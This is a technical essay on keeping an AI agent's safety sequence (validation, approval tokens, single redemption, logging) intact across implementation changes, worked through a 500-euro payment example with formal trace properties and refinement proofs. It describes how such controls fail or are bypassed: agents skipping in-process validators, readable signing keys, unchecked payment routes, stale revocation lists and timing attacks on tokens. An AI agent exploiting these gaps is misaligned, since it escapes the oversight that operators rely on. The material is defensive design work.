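# Keeping safety guarantees when the implementation changes: validator placement, token format and the safety sequence

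## The safety sequence and the choices made around it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions through other software, such as sending messages, changing files or moving money. In a carefully built system, a consequential action goes through a fixed series of steps called the safety sequence. People or programs settle exactly what the action is, check it, approve it, release it once, carry it out and record what happened. Engineers can build this sequence in many ways, and they often rebuild parts of it because models, servers and data formats change much faster than the reasons for the checks. They therefore need to know which properties must stay the same through those changes, and how to show that they did.

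### A payment of 500 euros

Suppose that an agent which handles a company's invoices asks to pay 500 euros to a supplier.

No one can check the request "Pay the supplier's invoice" if the amount and account number will come from a later lookup. The request must first become a complete record, such as 500.00 euros from one specified account to another for a specified invoice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, 2026) makes this condition central to its proposed standard for high-risk agent actions, which allows authority to go only to one "canonical, fully materialized" action. Canonical means that the data has a single agreed encoding, so two copies of the same request match byte for byte. Without a complete record, the validators may approve a supplier's name while the money goes to an account number that an attacker put in the address book an hour later.

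Validators then examine the record, and each returns a verdict. A validator may be a program that compares the amount with the invoice, a language model that reads the correspondence, or a person in accounts. Without validation, an agent that has misread an invoice or followed instructions hidden in a malicious email pays whatever it proposed. If validation comes after the payment, even a correct verdict is too late to stop it.

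Approval is a separate step, because several verdicts need a rule that turns them into one decision. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a language for specifying how people and agents share software work. Its validators return "pass", "warn" or "blocker". A single blocker stops the task, and otherwise a voting rule decides. Approval can still go wrong when every validator works. The evaluator in the researchers' own software at first counted warnings as approvals, and the four voting rules in their simulation all behaved identically until the researchers fixed the error. In the payment example, the same error would have counted a warning that the supplier's account number is new as a vote to pay.

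The decision now has to reach the effector, the component that makes the payment. It is usually sent as a validation token, which shows that one particular action was approved. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for delegation among several agents, the token carries a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the action's type, target and parameters. A token for 500 euros therefore fails when someone presents it with a request for 5,000. The token in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also carries a policy version, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the facts on which the decision relied. In that design the model never holds credentials for the payment interface, so it can propose a payment but cannot make one. Without a token or an equivalent, the payment service has only the agent's claim that somebody approved the payment. If the token is issued before the validators finish,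 a valid token exists for a payment they may still refuse.

Redemption means using the token to carry out the action. It happens at an enforcement point, where the running system can still refuse. Wu requires another validation then, and keeps the record of the release conditions separate from the grant that carries authority, so a favourable decision on file is not enough to authorise payment. The second check matters because a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. *Insuring Every Action* requires the executor to refuse the token if the relevant facts have changed since the system priced the action. The system must then start again from a new quote, fall back to a safe default or escalate.

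Redemption must also happen only once, which is difficult because networks time out and programs retry. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that making each token single-use is not enough. If a repeated confirmation request counts as a new confirmation, one decision by the user can produce two authorizations. Each could have its own valid single-use token, and the supplier would then receive 1,000 euros. Having every retry reuse the identifier of the original confirmation prevents this.

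Paying the supplier and marking the token as used should happen together. If the system marks the token and crashes before paying, the supplier gets nothing and the token can no longer be used. If it pays and crashes before marking the token, the token still works and the next retry pays again. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) prevents both failures by making the receipt, the used permit and the protected effect take hold at a single instant. This is hard to achieve for a bank transfer because the company's database and the bank's ledger are different systems, so the company has to rely on some procedure for reconciling them instead.

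The last step is to record what the agent proposed, which verdicts came back, which token the system used and what the effector did. Without this record, nobody can establish afterwards whether the validators ran. But the record does not replace refusal. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a clever attacker can undo the traces of tampering that a computer stores about itself.

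### When a check cannot finish

A system that fails closed refuses the payment whenever a validator times out, a field is missing or the log is unreachable. The validation rules in *Bounded Agents* follow this principle, denying payment if data is missing, the token has expired or the evidence store is unreachable. Because of the rule about the evidence store, the system must confirm before the payment that it will be able to write the final record, even though it writes that record afterwards.

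Failing closed follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults and traced to E. Glaser in 1965. It says that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. For example, an honest supplier wrongly left off an approved list goes unpaid and complains, but if a supplier is wrongly left off a banned list, money goes out and possibly nobody notices.

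Failing closed makes payments easier to block. Prifti and colleagues simulated a panel of five validators in which one always returned a blocker. That validator stopped every sound task under all four voting rules. Anyone who can break or capture a single validator in such a system can stop all payments. Refusing is also no longer safe once the money may already have left. If the bank's reply doesn't arrive, retrying may pay the supplier twice and not retrying may leave the supplier unpaid, so the system needs a reliable record of what it has already tried.

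### What engineers can vary

Nothing in the payment example depends on a particular server or file format. At least four things can change around it:

- Where the validators run: inside the agent's own process, in a gateway between the agent and the payment service, or within the payment service.
- How the token is encoded. It may be a signed piece of text, a compact binary object or a random number that points to a row in a database. Prifti and colleagues use signed, single-use web tokens in their own software, but they call tokens "one mechanism for enforcement" and count signed commits (signed entries in a code repository's history) as equally valid.
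- Which software, model or person decides. Replacing a language model with its next version belongs here, even if every other part of the system stays as it was.
- Where the system keeps its state, such as the list of used tokens and the remaining budget.

Two reasonable designs can handle state very differently. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* keeps each authorization in a durable record. A change of executor or session does not create a new authorization; the system must update or narrow the existing record, or ask the user for a new confirmation. Prifti and colleagues instead discard tokens whenever a session pauses and run the validators again when it resumes, because circumstances may have changed. Either design could keep the supplier's 500 euros from being paid twice, but an engineer who switches from one to the other must also move that protection. The durable design relies on the authorization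 record, while the design that discards tokens relies on the checkpoint, the saved state of the session, which must list the payment as completed. If a crash comes after the payment but before the checkpoint, revalidation could produce a fresh token for an invoice that the company has already paid.

Validation tokens are unrelated to the tokens that language models read and write, which are small units of text, often parts of words. Switching to a model that divides text differently changes the model tokens but not the format of the validation tokens.

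### The principle

The principle at issue is this: every admissible implementation must satisfy the same specification of the safety sequence.

The specification defines the steps by their function and order, without reference to servers, encodings or vendors. It can require that a payment follow an approval of exactly that payment, but not that the approval be a signed web token. "Admissible" describes any combination of placement, format, component and state that an organisation allows itself to put into service. It cannot mean "satisfies the specification", because then requiring admissible combinations to satisfy the specification would add nothing. Before a new combination goes live, someone has to show that it still meets the specification. If it does not, the organisation may not rewrite the specification to fit.

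The safety guarantees must be established again for each change to the implementation, because they don't carry over automatically. For example, if an engineer moves a validator from the payment service into the agent's own process, the agent may now be able to pay without calling it, even though the validator's code and verdicts are unchanged and all its tests still pass.

Two validators may disagree about whether the 500 euros are owed, but the sequence is intact with either one as long as no payment goes out without an approval. In their central result, Prifti and colleagues prove that in every run of a well-formed process, each execution follows a validation whose results produced the token for it, and that no decision by an agent can skip or reorder these steps. The theorem does not cover how good the validators' judgment is.

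Their proof depends on three assumptions: only validators can produce valid signatures, agents can reach only the tools exposed to them, and every operation passes through the engine that runs the process. All three concern the implementation, so a change of validator placement or token format can break them. If a new token format leaves the signing key where the agent can read it, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the system. Wu states that conformance to the proposed standard does not establish that every path to an action passes through the check, or that the effector faithfully carries out what it received; both depend on how an organisation deploys the standard. A company could therefore follow the standard for every payment on the checked route and still have another route that nobody checks.

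### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a "functional safety sequence" is much older than the phrase, which is not an established term. It is unrelated to the "implementation invariance" axiom proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017), which requires a method for explaining neural networks to give identical explanations for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

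The closest ancestor is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The operating systems of the day checked what users' programs did but mostly not their own code, which ran to 100,000 instructions or more and which nobody could verify. The panel proposed a monitor that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against what its user may do. Anderson distinguished this concept from its implementation, the reference validation mechanism, which had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. Designers were to choose between hardware and software for each use on grounds of efficiency. The plan also included a form of the obligation described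 above, since designers were to model the secure system first and then check, through several levels of implementation, that the result conformed to the model.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the condition of constant invocation its current name, complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. These other phases are easy to forget in the payment example. A nightly job that resends failed transfers is a path to the bank, and a restored backup is another if it brings back an old token list that marks used tokens as unused. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism toward any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the remembered result must change whenever the authority does. A validation token is a remembered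 result, so it needs an expiry time, a way to revoke it and another check at redemption.

The practice of separating a system's decisions from the machinery that enforces them comes from operating systems. In *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*, Brinch Hansen (1970) described the RC 4000, a computer whose core held all the privileged functions but had "no built-in strategy" for scheduling work or allocating resources. Users could replace the scheduling and allocation strategies without changing the core. In *HYDRA*, which describes an operating system built at Carnegie Mellon, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) credited him with the argument and named it the separation of mechanism and policy. They gave the example that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy".

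These designers wanted flexibility, so they kept the mechanism fixed and let the policies vary. The principle for safety sequences uses the same separation but keeps the required sequence fixed and lets the mechanism under it change. The RC 4000 already allowed a modest version of this. A program could replace an input or output device under the same name because other programs dealt with both through the same messages. Ordinary programs could also run unmodified under different operating systems, but Brinch Hansen stated that this required common agreement on the communication that could pass between a controlling program and the programs under it.

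## Writing the sequence as a rule about events

To check that two differently built systems follow the same safety sequence, an engineer needs a description of the sequence that mentions neither system. The engineer can write a fairly simple one by listing the kinds of event that matter and stating which orderings are acceptable. This approach comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that treats systems as mathematical objects.

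### Events, traces and safety properties

The payment of 500 euros needs five kinds of event. Here $a$ is the complete payment record, with the amount, both accounts and the invoice, and $k$ identifies one validation token.

- $\mathrm{propose}(a)$: the agent asks for action $a$.
- $\mathrm{allow}(a,k,e)$: the verdicts add up to an approval, and token $k$ now approves $a$ until time $e$.
- $\mathrm{revoke}(k)$: someone withdraws that approval.
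- $\mathrm{execute}(a,k)$: the effector carries out $a$ on the strength of token $k$.
- $\mathrm{record}(a,k)$: the system stores what happened.

Each event also has a time. A trace is the ordered list of events in one run, so an ordinary payment has the trace propose, allow, execute, record. These definitions do not depend on where the validators run or on whether $k$ is a serial number inside a signed document or a random string in a database.

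A rule about payments divides all possible traces into those it permits and those it forbids. Computer scientists call the permitted set a property. "No payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property, which in Leslie Lamport's informal description from 1977 means that nothing bad ever happens. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), give the standard formal version. A set of traces $P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$,

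$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{<i}\,\tau \notin P$$

where $\sigma_{<i}$ is the opening part of $\sigma$, cut off after $i$ events, and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, whenever a trace breaks the rule, some finite opening part of it has already broken the rule beyond repair. An unapproved payment fits this definition, because an approval that arrives a minute later doesn't undo it.

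"Every approved invoice is eventually paid" is a liveness property, not a safety property. No finite trace can show that it has been broken, because however long the supplier has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow. The formal definition goes back to the work of Alpern and Schneider, who showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) how to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original. The split matters for payments because a service that refuses every request satisfies every safety rule, so a company that wants its suppliers paid has to state that requirement separately.

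If the last step of the sequence is written as "every payment is eventually recorded", it is a liveness property, so no check made at the moment of payment can enforce it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a company's proposal for verifying what agents do, is stricter and requires the effector to send an entry to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgement before it commits any lasting change. "No payment without an earlier entry in the record" is a safety property, and an enforcement point can refuse a payment that would break it.

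Some security rules depend on comparing several possible runs, so they cannot be written as sets of traces, and the methods below do not cover them. The usual example is a rule about what an outsider can infer.

### A state machine that can refuse

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, because it observes a single run, has no information about later steps, and must make any rejection after finitely many steps.

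He also described a simple machine for this, the security automaton. It has a set of states $Q$, some of them initial, a set of input symbols $I$, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times I \to 2^Q$ that gives the possible next states for each state and input. Each step the monitored program is about to take becomes an input. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the program may take the step. Otherwise the mechanism stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

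The payment needs slightly more memory. For each token $k$ the machine works like this:

| State of token $k$ | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unissued | $\mathrm{allow}(a,k,e)$ | Approved for $a$ until $e$ |
| Approved for $a$ until $e$ | $\mathrm{execute}(a,k)$ before $e$ | Used |
| Approved for $a$ until $e$ | $\mathrm{revoke}(k)$ at time $r$ | Approved for $a$ until $e$, revoked at $r$ |
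| Approved for $a$ until $e$, revoked at $r$ | $\mathrm{execute}(a,k)$ before $e$ and no later than $r+D$ | Used |

The machine refuses any execute event that matches no row, and any other unmatched event leaves the state unchanged. $D$ is the longest time the system may keep honouring a token after someone revokes it. Setting $D$ to zero requires a revocation to reach the enforcement point instantly, which is difficult when the revocation happens on a different machine.

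Schneider's mechanism stops the whole program, which would be excessive for one bad invoice. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, defines monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert others. A payment service suppresses an action when it rejects one transfer and continues with the next.

Not every safety property is enforceable. Basin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or an administrator changing someone's permissions. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this because every violation is a login, which it can refuse. In another, every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. This rule is violated when the clock ticks, which a monitor cannot prevent.

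The payment rule is enforceable. The payment service cannot control revocations or the passage of time, but a violation always occurs at an execute event, which the service can refuse. The rule "every revocation must reach the payment service within 60 seconds" would not be enforceable, because the service could not prevent a violation on a bad network. It could only refuse to pay while it was out of contact.

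For the machine to work, the program must also be unable to alter the machine's state, and every relevant step must reach the machine. The second condition is the 1970s requirement of complete mediation. Schneider points out that the rule about sending messages works only if the event "send" covers every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For payments, "execute" must include the nightly job that resends failed transfers. Rhodes and Kang treat the completeness of the trace as an explicit assumption with its own probability of failure. They show that the assumption holds if only the effector has credentials for making lasting changes and the effector always obtains the recorder's acknowledgement before making one.

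### The payment rule

The same rule can take the form of a formula. Let $x_j$ be the event at position $j$ of a trace and $t_j$ its time. Every token identifier appears in at most one allow event. Then for all $j$, $a$ and $k$, if $x_j = \mathrm{execute}(a,k)$, all of the following must hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\exists\, i<j\ \exists e:\ x_i = \mathrm{allow}(a,k,e)\ \wedge\ t_j < e && \text{(binding and expiry)}\\
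&\forall\, m<j\ \forall b:\ x_m \neq \mathrm{execute}(b,k) && \text{(single use)}\\
&\forall\, m<j:\ x_m = \mathrm{revoke}(k) \Rightarrow t_j - t_m \le D && \text{(revocation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, each execution of an action follows an approval of the same action. At that point, the approval's token has not expired, has not been used before, and was not revoked more than $D$ ago.

The binding clause uses the same letter $a$ for the approved action and the executed action, so the two must match. It excludes a payment that nobody approved and a payment approved only afterwards. It also excludes a payment of 5,000 euros on an approval for 500, or a payment of the right sum to the wrong account, because those are different actions from the ones approved. The expiry clause excludes the use of a token that the agent has kept since last month, when the facts behind the approval were different.

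The single-use clause stops a retry from paying again with the same token, but it doesn't stop a system from issuing two tokens for one decision, the danger that *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes. Excluding that case requires another clause, for instance that no two execute events in a trace concern the same invoice.

The revocation clause gives people a way to change their minds, with a known limit on how long the change takes to have effect.

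Published specifications include different sets of these clauses. Prifti and colleagues prove a guarantee close to the binding clause. In their formal language, a token consists of an identifier, a reference to a task, the validators' signatures and a timestamp. The token has no field for a policy version, and the language has no revocation event. Implementations may add expiry.

Rhodes and Kang take nearly the opposite approach. In their system, a contract sets out what one execution may do, and a gateway makes the individual decisions. Each action with an outside effect requires an earlier "allow" decision from the gateway, a contract that is within its validity period, and no revocation in the log before the time of the action. That amounts to $D=0$, measured at the log. But as stated, the condition compares only the action's capability (such as the right to place orders) with the approved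 scope, not the amounts. It also requires exactly one gateway decision for each action but does not require the decisions to be different, so two payments could cite the same one.

### What such a rule often leaves out

Even with all its clauses, the formula leaves open some questions that an implementer will have to answer. If the specification doesn't answer them, two implementers may choose different answers and both comply with it.

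One of them is the policy version. Suppose that validators approve the payment at 11:55 under a limit of 1,000 euros, and at noon the company lowers the limit to 400. The token is still valid under the formula. If the company wants to exclude the payment, the specification has to add a policy version $p$ to the allow event and require that $p$ still be in force at time $t_j$.

The rule also does not fully define behaviour on failure. The payment service may not know whether someone has revoked the token. If its connection to the revocation list has been down for longer than $D$, refusing is the only response that is certain to comply with the revocation clause, so failing closed follows from the rule. The rule does not determine what the agent should do after the refusal. Another failure occurs when the bank never replies. If "execute" means the moment when the bank confirms, a lost confirmation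 leaves the token unused, and a retry pays twice without breaking the single-use clause. The specification should therefore define "execute" as the moment when the payment request leaves the company's system.

The delay $D$ is often missing, and then nobody can tell whether a service that checks a two-minute-old copy of the revocation list is correct. A value for $D$ also needs a specified clock to measure it against. If the clocks on the machine that logs revocations and the machine that makes payments differ by 20 seconds, the engineer has to subtract 20 seconds from the delay that $D$ allows.

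Simultaneous use is harder to see, because a trace puts events in a single order while real servers can act at the same time. Two copies of the payment service can each look up $k$, find it unused and pay. The resulting trace contains two execute events with the same $k$, which the single-use clause forbids, even though each copy checked correctly. The state machine in the table avoids this because it handles one event at a time and changes state before reading the next. A specification for several servers should explicitly require that checking and claiming a token be one indivisible step. Rhodes and Kang require any two effects on the same resource to have a definite order in the record, which makes a double payment easier to find but does not by itself forbid it.

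### From an implementation to the rule

A real payment system inserts database rows and opens network connections rather than producing events labelled "allow" and "execute", so someone has to define which operations count as which event. The usual tool is an abstraction function, which maps each state of the implementation to the specification state it represents.

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, worked out when such a function proves that an implementation is correct. They divide the state of a system into a part that is visible from outside and an internal part. An implementation is correct if the specification also allows every visible behaviour that the implementation can produce, and this relation is refinement. For the payment system, the visible part can be the latest abstract event and its time, and the internal part includes all the tables and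 queues. A function $f$ from implementation states to specification states is a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

1. $f$ leaves the visible part of the state unchanged.
2. $f$ takes every initial state of the implementation to an initial state of the specification.
3. Whenever the implementation can step from $s$ to $s'$, the specification can step from $f(s)$ to $f(s')$, or else $f(s) = f(s')$.
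4. Every run of the implementation, seen through $f$, meets the specification's additional requirements, which are normally its liveness requirements.

A pure safety rule has no additional requirements, so the fourth condition drops out. The remaining conditions concern only initial states and single steps, so an engineer can go through the gateway's operations one at a time without reasoning about whole runs. If a run starts in a permitted state and no step leads out of the permitted states, the whole run is safe. Prifti and colleagues' proof is likewise an induction on the length of the trace, with one case for each rule of their engine. They have checked the core of the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, though only for a single loop of the process.

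Extra internal steps do no harm because the rule includes the words "or else $f(s) = f(s')$". Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, gives the example of a digital clock whose minute display is covered with tape. The obvious specification of the visible display is that every step adds one to the hour, with 12 followed by 1. When the tape is removed, the hour display behaves exactly as before, but the clock violates the specification because many steps change only the minutes. The specification should have permitted steps that leave the hour unchanged. Similarly, a gateway that encrypts its traffic, writes a debugging log or consults an additional validator takes steps that add no abstract event, and a well-written rule permits any number of them.

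Lamport later replaces the clock in his example with one that goes from 7:59 to 7:00 and then to 8:00, because its two displays do not change at the same instant. He adds a variable that is true while the clock is changing the hour. The mapping then converts the intermediate 7:00 to 7:59, so the new clock correctly implements the old one. Payment systems have many such intermediate states.

### Two implementations of one payment

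Implementation A uses an opaque token, a random string that means nothing until someone looks it up. A central gateway stores the approvals and holds the only credential for the bank. Implementation B uses a signed token, which contains the approval details. An approval service signs the token. The payment tool, the program the agent calls to make a payment, holds the bank credential and checks the token without contacting the approval service. Let $D$ be 60 seconds.

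| Abstract event | A: opaque token, central gateway | B: signed token, payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{propose}(a)$ | 10:00:00. The agent sends the payment record to the gateway. | 10:00:00. The agent sends the payment record to the approval service. |
| none | 10:00:02. The validators return their verdicts. | 10:00:02. The validators return their verdicts. |
| $\mathrm{allow}(a,k,\text{10:10:00})$ | 10:00:05. The gateway stores a row under the random string $k$, with $a$, the expiry time and the status "open". | 10:00:05. The approval service signs a token that contains $k$, a hash of $a$ and the expiry time. |
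| none | | 10:02:40. The tool downloads the list of revoked tokens. |
| none | 10:03:00. The gateway finds the row, compares the request with $a$ and changes the status to "claimed". | 10:03:00. The tool checks the signature, hash, expiry time and revocation list, then enters $k$ in its table of used tokens. |
| $\mathrm{execute}(a,k)$ | 10:03:01. The gateway sends the payment to the bank. | 10:03:01. The tool sends the payment to the bank. |
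| $\mathrm{record}(a,k)$ | 10:03:02. The gateway writes the log entry. | 10:03:02. The tool writes the log entry. |

Both runs give the same abstract trace, and it satisfies the rule. The approval comes before the payment and concerns the same $a$, the payment happens seven minutes before the token expires, and nobody has used or revoked $k$. To show that A and B always comply, and not just in these two runs, the engineer has to consider every step that could lead to a payment.

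*Binding.* The gateway in A sends the bank the record stored in the row. The tool in B hashes the exact record it is about to send and compares the result with the hash in the token. B therefore also assumes that only the approval service has the signing key and that nobody can find two payment records with the same hash.

Both programs check the expiry time when they claim the token, but the payment leaves up to a second later. A token that expires at 10:10:00 could be claimed at 10:09:59.5 and produce a payment at 10:10:00.3. The abstract machine has no transition for a payment after expiry, so the third condition on mappings fails. Ordinary testing would probably never have found this. The programs can fix it by refusing claims in the final second before expiry and abandoning any payment that hasn't left within a second of its claim.

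A enforces single use by changing a token from "open" to "claimed" in one database operation, which succeeds for only one of two simultaneous requests. B uses a table of used tokens that rejects duplicates, provided that every copy of the tool shares that table. Between the claim and the payment, both systems are in a state like the odd 7:00, in which the token is no longer available but no payment has occurred. The mapping should assign this state to "approved" until the payment is sent. If the program crashes at that point, the supplier goes unpaid but the rule still holds, as long as the restarted program doesn't automatically retry claimed payments.

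*Revocation.* In A, a revocation changes the row directly, so only a payment that the gateway has already claimed can still go out, at most a second later. The tool in B uses a copy of the revocation list. Suppose it claims a token only when its copy is at most 50 seconds old, counting from the start of the download. Any revocation missing from the copy is then at most 51 seconds old when the payment leaves. Both systems comply with a $D$ of 60 seconds, but only A would comply if $D$ were 10 seconds.

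To save space, the tool in B deletes the identifiers of expired tokens from its table of used tokens. This is harmless because nobody can redeem an expired token. But the abstract machine's state permanently records that $k$ is used, and no function of B's current state can supply that fact once the identifier is deleted. Abadi and Lamport list this among the reasons why a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping. Their solution is a history variable, an imaginary addition to the implementation that records past events without affecting its behaviour.

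They add prophecy variables for the reverse case, where the specification makes a choice before the implementation does. With both kinds of variable, they prove that a mapping exists for every correct implementation of a safety specification written in a suitable form. If an engineer can't find a mapping for such a specification, either the implementation is incorrect or the engineer has missed a mapping that exists. Prophecy variables turned out to be hard to use, and *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) offers an easier kind.

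### When the account number changes after approval

Suppose B's hash covers the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice, and the tool looks up the account number when it pays. The validators saw the supplier's real account. At 10:02:30 somebody replaces it in the address book.

At 10:03:00 every check in the tool succeeds. The signature is genuine, the name, amount and invoice match the hash, and the token is unexpired, unused and unrevoked. The bank then receives a different action $a'$, with the new account number, and the trace is

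$$\mathrm{propose}(a),\ \mathrm{allow}(a,k,\text{10:10:00}),\ \mathrm{execute}(a',k),\ \mathrm{record}(a',k).$$

The binding clause fails because the trace contains no allow event for $a'$, but the single-use and revocation clauses hold. A would have the same fault if its gateway stored a supplier's name and looked up the account later, so signed tokens are not the cause. Putting the account number into $a$ before validation and sending the bank exactly that record fixes the fault in either system.

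The engineer will find this fault only if the mapping takes the action in "execute" from what the tool sends to the bank. If the mapping takes it from the token instead, which is easy to do because the token is in the log, both events will contain $a$ and the faulty system will pass.

### A mapping that leaves out revocation

The same thing can happen to an entire kind of event. Suppose a version of B was built without the download of the revocation list. At 10:01:00 a clerk notices that the invoice is a duplicate and revokes the token. At 10:03:01 the tool still pays the invoice, 121 seconds after the revocation, when $D$ allows only 60. The true trace is propose, allow, revoke, execute, record, which breaks the revocation clause.

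Suppose the engineer's mapping treats the clerk's action as an internal step with no abstract event, like writing a line to a debugging log. The mapped trace is then propose, allow, execute, record, the same as the trace of the correct systems. Because the initial states match and every step corresponds either to a permitted step or to no change, the faulty tool counts as an implementation of the rule under this mapping.

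Abadi and Lamport's first condition excludes this mapping, because $f$ must preserve the visible part of the state and revocation is visible. The condition only works if someone has already declared revocation to be visible. Abadi and Lamport take the correspondence between visible states as given, and they point out that without one the question of correctness has no answer. If a specification requires a register to contain −3 and the implementation stores the bits 1111100, nobody can say whether it complies until someone has decided how to read the bits. The proof assumes that decision, so it can't be used to check it. Lamport notes a related way to cheat. If the relation between the old clock and the new one covers no runs, everything one tries to prove about it is true, so he requires the relation to cover every run of the new clock.

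The people who write the rule should therefore also write the mapping from real events to the events in the rule, before anyone starts the proof and without looking at what the implementation logs. For "revoke", they would list the clerk's button, a telephone call from the fraud team, the departure of the manager who gave the approval, and anything else the company regards as withdrawing it. They can then test the mapping on known bad runs. If it turns the run with a payment 121 seconds after the clerk's revocation into a permitted trace, the mapping is wrong, even if the proof is valid.

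## Guarantees that survive a correct change and guarantees that do not

If the mapping is sound and the engineer has checked every step of a new payment tool against the rule, the specification allows every trace of the tool. That is enough to preserve many guarantees, but others can be lost even when the refinement proof is correct.

### Why the payment rule survives

Let $S$ be the set of traces that the specification allows, $I$ the set of traces of the implementation, seen through the mapping, and $P$ the set of all traces that have some property. The implementation refines the specification, so $I \subseteq S$. Every allowed trace has the property, so $S \subseteq P$. Therefore

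$$I \subseteq S \subseteq P, \quad\text{and so}\quad I \subseteq P.$$

McLean (1994) explains in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that refinement cannot introduce new behaviour, so whatever is true of every original trace is true of every remaining one.

The argument holds for any property $P$ of single traces, including binding, expiry, single use, revocation and any that an auditor thinks of later. The auditor can check the specification once, and the answer holds for both the opaque token and the signed one. Liveness properties such as "every approved invoice is eventually paid" survive too, provided the proof included Abadi and Lamport's fourth condition, which concerns liveness.

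Mantel (2001) notes that safety and liveness properties survive most standard forms of refinement, but that properties about the flow of information generally do not. When a property survives refinement, engineers who build a system in stages don't have to check it again at each stage.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose that the company sometimes investigates a supplier for fraud, and the supplier must not find out. Let $h$ be 1 if the supplier is under investigation and 0 if not. Each payment carries a reference number that the supplier sees on a bank statement, and the specification lets its last digit $o$ be either 0 or 1. If we write each trace as a pair $(h,o)$, the specification allows four:

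$$S = \{(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (1,1)\}.$$

A supplier who sees a 1 learns nothing, because a 1 is possible with or without an investigation.

Then an engineer who wants to sort payments more easily sets the last digit to $h$. The new system has only the traces $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Both are in $S$, so the proof of refinement succeeds, but a supplier who works out the scheme can now read the secret from the bank statement. The secret was safe before because the other two traces were also possible.

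*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar example, in which a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit becomes one that always outputs the secret bit. Morgan calls this problem the refinement paradox and says that traditional refinement "does not preserve ignorance". According to Guttman's *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, Morgan cites J. Jacob for the paradox, although Jacob does not use the term.

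No rule that checks traces one at a time can define what it means to keep a secret, as McLean shows by contradiction. Suppose a system kept the secret exactly when all its traces belonged to some set $P$. A system that can produce every possible trace keeps the secret, because everything an outsider sees is compatible with every value of the secret. $P$ would therefore have to contain every possible trace, and every system would count as keeping the secret, including one that copies it to the bank statement. McLean also points out that removing possible outputs, without adding any low-level detail, can make a channel carry information when it carried none before.

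### Rules about whole systems

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for guarantees of this kind. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Since a system can be described by its set of traces, a hyperproperty is in effect a set of acceptable systems. A system $T$ satisfies a trace property $P$ if $T \subseteq P$, and a hyperproperty $H$ if $T \in H$. Refinement removes traces from $T$. The remaining set is still a subset of $P$, but it may no longer be a member of $H$.

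Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a system satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every system made from a subset of its traces. The secrecy requirement could therefore be better written as a rule that any two payments with the same public details must have the same last digit. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a general rule of this type, observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to an outsider. Violating such a rule takes a pair of traces, and any pair in the refined system was already in the original, so refinement cannot introduce a violation.

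The original specification fails the new requirement because it allows either digit for the same payment. The company has to determine the digit in advance, for example by computing it from the invoice number. The requirement also forbids some harmless variation. If outsiders can see the order in which two servers finish their work, that order cannot change from one day to the next, even when it has nothing to do with any secret.

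Generalized noninterference, an older rule, permits such variation but is not subset-closed. For any two traces, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so an implementation that drops the third trace breaks the rule.

When a violation never involves more than a fixed number of traces, an engineer can check for it with ordinary methods. For the last digit, the engineer runs two copies of the gateway side by side, with the same public details but different values of $h$, and treats the pair as one system. "The two digits never differ" is then a safety property of the combined system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends this technique to a larger class of hyperproperties. Another approach is to require a stricter relation than ordinary refinement. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*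 (2021) discusses one, studied by Attiya and Enea, that preserves all hyperproperties.

### Timing, chance and availability

Timing can reveal a secret in the same way as the last digit. Suppose a gateway compares the token it receives with the stored token character by character and stops at the first mismatch. A refusal then takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find a token of 32 hexadecimal characters one position at a time, with at most $16 \times 32 = 512$ different guesses instead of up to $16^{32}$, although each guess may need many repetitions to average out noise. If the specification leaves out the times of refusals, the traces don't show the problem. If it includes them but only requires a refusal within one second, every trace is still acceptable. The one-second limit survives refinement, but it doesn't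 stop the delay from depending on the token.

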